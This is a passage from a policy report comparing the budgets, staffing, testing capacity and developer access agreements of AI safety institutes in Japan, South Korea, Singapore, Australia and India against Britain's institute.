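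By the time of the workshop, Japan had more testing experience to share than it had in the summer. Its institute had tested how well models write attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22.

Japan and South Korea both found in 2025 that attacks work better in their own languages than in English, so this is an obvious subject for a joint test. They discussed multilingual evaluation at the workshop, but the announcement includes no agreement, joint project or date for another meeting.

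## The five institutes compared on money, people and ability to test

Japan's institute has far more money than the other four, but only for about a year. South Korea's and Australia's each receive about $6 million a year. Singapore's probably has less than half that for AI safety, and India's has less than half a million dollars. The table compares them with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| | Money for one year | In US dollars | Only for the institute? | Headcount | Testers or AI safety researchers | Main source of staff | Own tests of frontier models |
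|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion, once | $59 million | partly | 31, including concurrent posts | unknown | host agency, ministries, companies | yes, on writing attack code |
| South Korea | ₩8.9 billion | $6.0 million | yes | unknown | 6 | host laboratory, recruits | commercial models, for data leaks |
| Singapore | S$10 million for the whole centre; perhaps S$2–3.3 million for AI safety | $7.8 million; perhaps $1.6–2.6 million | no | unknown | about 6 at the university | university, IMDA | commercial models, for data leaks |
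| Australia | A$8.8 million | $6.1 million | yes | unknown | unknown | recruits | yes, according to the government; no results published |
| India | ₹41 million | $0.5 million | no | unknown | unknown | officials with other jobs | none known |
| Britain | £66 million | $89 million | yes | about 200 | more than 100 | universities, AI companies | yes, including before release |

The conversions use 150 yen (April 2026), 1,480 won (2025), S$1.28 (October 2026), A$1.44 (March 2026) and a rounded 90 rupees to the US dollar, and US$1.342 to the pound (October 2026).

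The Australian institute's budget averages A$8.8 million a year after the first year. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic (2026) equated US$50,000 with about A$72,000. At that rate, A$1.44 to the US dollar, the budget is US$6.1 million a year. At A$1.35, it would be US$6.5 million. Because the exchange rate can change the figure this much, Australia's small lead over South Korea means very little.

Japan's figure is the hardest to compare because it is not an annual budget. If the institute could spread the 8.8 billion yen over the three years of its official roadmap, it would have about $20 million a year, still more than three times South Korea's budget. But both project plans for spending the money end in March 2027, and some of it goes to another laboratory.

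South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India together have about $15 million a year for this work, even on the highest guess for Singapore's budget. That is a sixth of Britain's budget. Only Japan has published a headcount, and none of the five has published a full-time-equivalent staff figure.

International rankings may not show these differences. The scorecard in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records only whether a country has a national institution or programme for AI safety research, has dedicated government funding, has published research, and takes part in international studies or joint evaluations. A country that spends half a million dollars a year can therefore meet as many of these criteria as one that spends $89 million.

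### Hosts, loans and one-off money

An institute inside an existing organisation can start quickly. Singapore's already had researchers on the day it was designated. Japan's opened two months after the prime minister ordered it, and South Korea's six months after the president promised it. Germany has since done the same. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government decided on an institute on 8 June 2026 and had a small core of staff working inside two existing agencies by early August. Like Japan's, it is starting as a "virtual institution", and its permanent legal form and financial freedom are still undecided.

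Being hosted by an existing body did not give the institutes in Australia or India a fast start. Australia's took about seven months to go from announcement to first tests, and India's still did not formally exist after 20 months. The hosts that started quickly probably had an advantage because they already employed researchers or engineers who could move to the new work, whereas a government department or funding programme mostly employs officials. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that expanding an existing body can be more bureaucratic, but cites Singapore as proof that it need not be slow.

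A host can also make an institute's budget difficult to find. In Japan, nobody outside the government can separate the institute's regular money from its host's operating grant. In Singapore, AI safety shares a grant with privacy and digital identity. South Korea's figure became public because a lawmaker asked for it. Australia's institute is a branch of a department, but officials listed its funding separately for the Senate. Britain's institute, also part of a department, publishes its budget. The other governments could mostly solve this problem by giving the institute its own line in the budget.

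Secondment mainly affects Japan's institute. The 13 officials whom the government planned to lend it bring knowledge of their ministries, but stay for only a year or two. If an official needs three months to learn the job, the institute gets nine months of full work from a one-year loan and 21 months from a two-year loan.

The ministries may gain more from these secondments than the institute does. In a proposal reproduced by Japan's Cabinet Office, the ruling party argues that every ministry needs its own specialists in AI safety and should therefore send people to the institute. When an official returns to the health ministry after two years, the institute loses a staff member, but the ministry may gain the specialist it needs. This is a good reason for the government to use secondments, but not to rely on them to build a testing team. In South Korea, staff who moved to the institute from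 elsewhere in ETRI still have the same employer, so they have no fixed return date.

Japan is also the clearest example of one-off money being easier to spend on contractors than on long-term staff. The institute had to spend a large sum by March 2027, and its project plans give most of the technical work to companies. Singapore's grant will run out too, but it lasts five years, which is long enough to employ a researcher through several projects. India's government set a five-year budget but spent little of it, partly because it had not yet built the organisations that would use the money. Only Australia has published plans for funding with no end date, and it has used a fairly small budget to hire people with experience at Britain's institute and Google DeepMind.

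Public pay makes technical hiring harder, but governments can raise it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists base pay for senior technical posts as $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's institute. The British institute pays more even though it is part of a government department.

Ten senior testers at about $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year before overheads. That is a quarter of the South Korean or Australian budget. India's annual allocation would pay for three testers. Japan's institute blames limits on civil servants' pay for some of its hiring problems. South Korea's institute has more freedom over salaries through its host, yet it had only six testers in September 2026. Higher pay will not help much if an institute lacks approved posts or the money to fill them.

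### How large does an institute need to be?

Those who want larger institutes usually point to Britain's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release. In one case, according to Money Today (2026), it received OpenAI's latest model early and tested it on a simulated company network with 32 stages. An institute needs a standing team to build and maintain such a network, because it cannot wait until a model arrives to start recruiting.

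The team also needs secure computers. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that commercial cloud services could be a problem for tests that put powerful models under stress or use sensitive data. South Korea's institute rents two of its five servers from a private cloud company, and private cloud companies also host most of India's national computing pool. These companies' chips are good enough for many tests, but a developer may refuse to put an unreleased model on them.

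The argument for a small institute is that it can draw on work others already do. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (September 2025) listed 20 projects at its five partner organisations. The National Institute of Informatics was working on automated red teaming over several turns of conversation and on large-scale safety reviews by people. RIKEN was studying how attacks on AI work, and the communications laboratory NICT was developing a way to check a model's statements against the web. An office of 30 that could steer all of this would have far more expertise available than its own staff could provide.

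NICT is extending its testing work with two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤* (2026) reports that in the next fiscal year they plan to start running a platform that continually tests generative AI with awkward questions. Such a test is harder for developers to train for than a fixed list of questions. If Japan's institute can use the platform, it does not need to build its own.

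Small institutes can also specialise in local languages or particular uses of AI. Ajay argues in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* that most Southeast Asian countries have turned to checking and accrediting AI products already in use because they have no leverage from computing power. He has a commercial interest in this approach, since he works at Citadel AI, which sells AI testing. The approach is still sensible for a country whose people mostly use foreign models.

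Japan's institute had partnerships with the laboratories but had not managed to lead their work. In March 2026, about 19 months after the partnership agreements, officials recorded a request for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly. They also planned to map the partners' projects and look for gaps, which a coordinating office would normally do first. The institute probably had little influence because the laboratories had their own budgets and did not depend on it for money.

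International cooperation also has limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Inspect, Britain's free testing software, gives more countries the ability to test, but it calls the international network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. This is probably too pessimistic, since eight people from Singapore and South Korea published a useful test of data leaks without American help two months after the paper appeared.

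The right size therefore depends on the job. The Seoul statement of 2024 left governments free to choose, since it described the institutes' role as research, testing "and/or" guidance, as Pralle and colleagues quote it. Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the world's approaches into three models in its slides of April 2026. The last column below is an estimate of what each would need:

| Model | Examples in the slides | Purpose | Resources needed |
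|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | Britain, United States | measure models and avoid surprises | permanent testers, secure computing, early access |
| Regulation | European Union, with France | enforce rules and update them | legal powers, investigators, testers who can check companies' claims |
| Research community | Singapore, Canada, South Korea | produce guidance that companies can apply | a few experts, grants, shared tools |

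Singapore fits the research model well because its small team and IMDA's tools are roughly enough for guidance and for tests of ordinary products. South Korea fits less well because its six testers also examine models for cyber and biological risks, which is in-house testing work that needs more than six people. The scheme does not cover India, but India's plan to fund universities is closest to the research model.

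Australia is also missing from the scheme. Its government promised in-house testing and now also wants the institute to carry out assessments that a regulator can enforce. The two jobs may conflict, because a company may volunteer less information to testers whose findings could lead to a fine. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups in Germany want the country's institute to be clearly separate from regulators, so that developers will trust it and cooperate. However, an institute with legal backing doesn't depend on companies volunteering information.

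Japan's Cabinet Office wants to combine the best parts of all three models. Companies and researchers would help create the benchmarks, the government would be able to run its own tests, and the institute would give technical support for rules when necessary. Each part makes sense, but combining them takes the resources of all three. The roadmap's target is 100 staff by March 2029, half the number Britain's institute already has, for a wider range of duties.

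Earlier studies sorted the institutes differently. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, grouped Japan with Britain and the United States as technical government institutions, and compared them with Singapore and others. In 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that its institute could not carry out evaluations by itself. Both descriptions can be correct, because the study compared how governments designed the institutes, while the Cabinet Office judged what Japan's could do. The Centre for Future Generations also put Japan with the United States, among countries building an institute from the ground up, although both institutes sit inside older agencies. These groupings help explain an institute's purpose, but they don't show whether it has enough people.

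### Do agreements with developers bring early access?

A bigger team can test unreleased models only if developers share them. The American institute obtained a clear promise in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to CAISI. The agreements in the Asia-Pacific region are weaker:

| Date | Parties | Main content | Access before release |
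|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Japan's institute and Anthropic | exchange of information and good practice on evaluation | not in the published summary |
| April 2026 | Australian government and Anthropic | technical exchanges with the institute | not in the text |
| May 2026 | Japan's institute and OpenAI | exchange of views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | not in the published summary |
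| June 2026 | South Korea's institute and OpenAI | sharing of test methods; evaluation in Korean | not in press coverage |
| June 2026 | South Korea's science ministry and Anthropic | cyber risks, misuse in Korean, red teaming of agents | not in press coverage |
| October 2026 | Singapore's digital ministry and Anthropic | technical exchanges on evaluating models | none promised, according to Anthropic |

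Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) summarizes Japan's agreement with Anthropic, focusing on methods that companies can use to evaluate AI models. The later agreement with OpenAI is even more tentative. Its purpose is to explore possible cooperation, according to Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026).

Anthropic described its arrangements more generously when it announced the Australian agreement. It promised to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and compared this with its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. Japan may therefore have received a model early without publishing the fact, but the sentence covers three countries and does not specify which got early access. In November 2026, Japan was still planning to ask American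 AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Such data is different from access to a model, but the plan suggests that the existing agreements had not given Japan everything it wanted.

The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic, which promises "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutes, including Australia's. It does not promise joint evaluations or early access, and it is not meant to have legal effect. Anthropic could still provide both, since the two sides may make separate arrangements. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Shepparton News that Australia needed real funding as well as a non-binding memorandum, and that it also had to make sure other developers' models were safe.

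By May 2026, South Korea's science ministry had asked OpenAI to work with the institute and was also trying to join Project Glasswing, an AI security group led by Anthropic, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The agreement with OpenAI followed in June. Digital Today reported that it was OpenAI's fourth with a national institute and that the two sides had yet to settle specific tasks and a schedule. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* describes a separate agreement that includes red teaming of AI agents. Of all the South Korean terms, red teaming comes closest to actual testing, but it can take place after release.

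There is no public evidence that any of the five institutes has tested a frontier model before its release. Some may have done so in secret, and India's dealings with developers are especially unclear. The agreements with developers still have some value, because a tester who can ask a developer how a model works will waste less time and may learn about a flaw sooner.

Even Britain's better access depends on goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month. By October the institute had regained access, including to Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Argon, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. The British government had to negotiate with Washington to keep this access. Japan, South Korea and Australia are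 also American allies and could negotiate too, but they have less testing experience to offer in return.

Early access would also strain a small staff. Money Today reported a proposal for developers to give government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models before release. Six testers have about 126 working days between them in a month. If they split these equally among cyber attacks, biology and safeguards, each subject would get 42 days, and they would have no time for other work.
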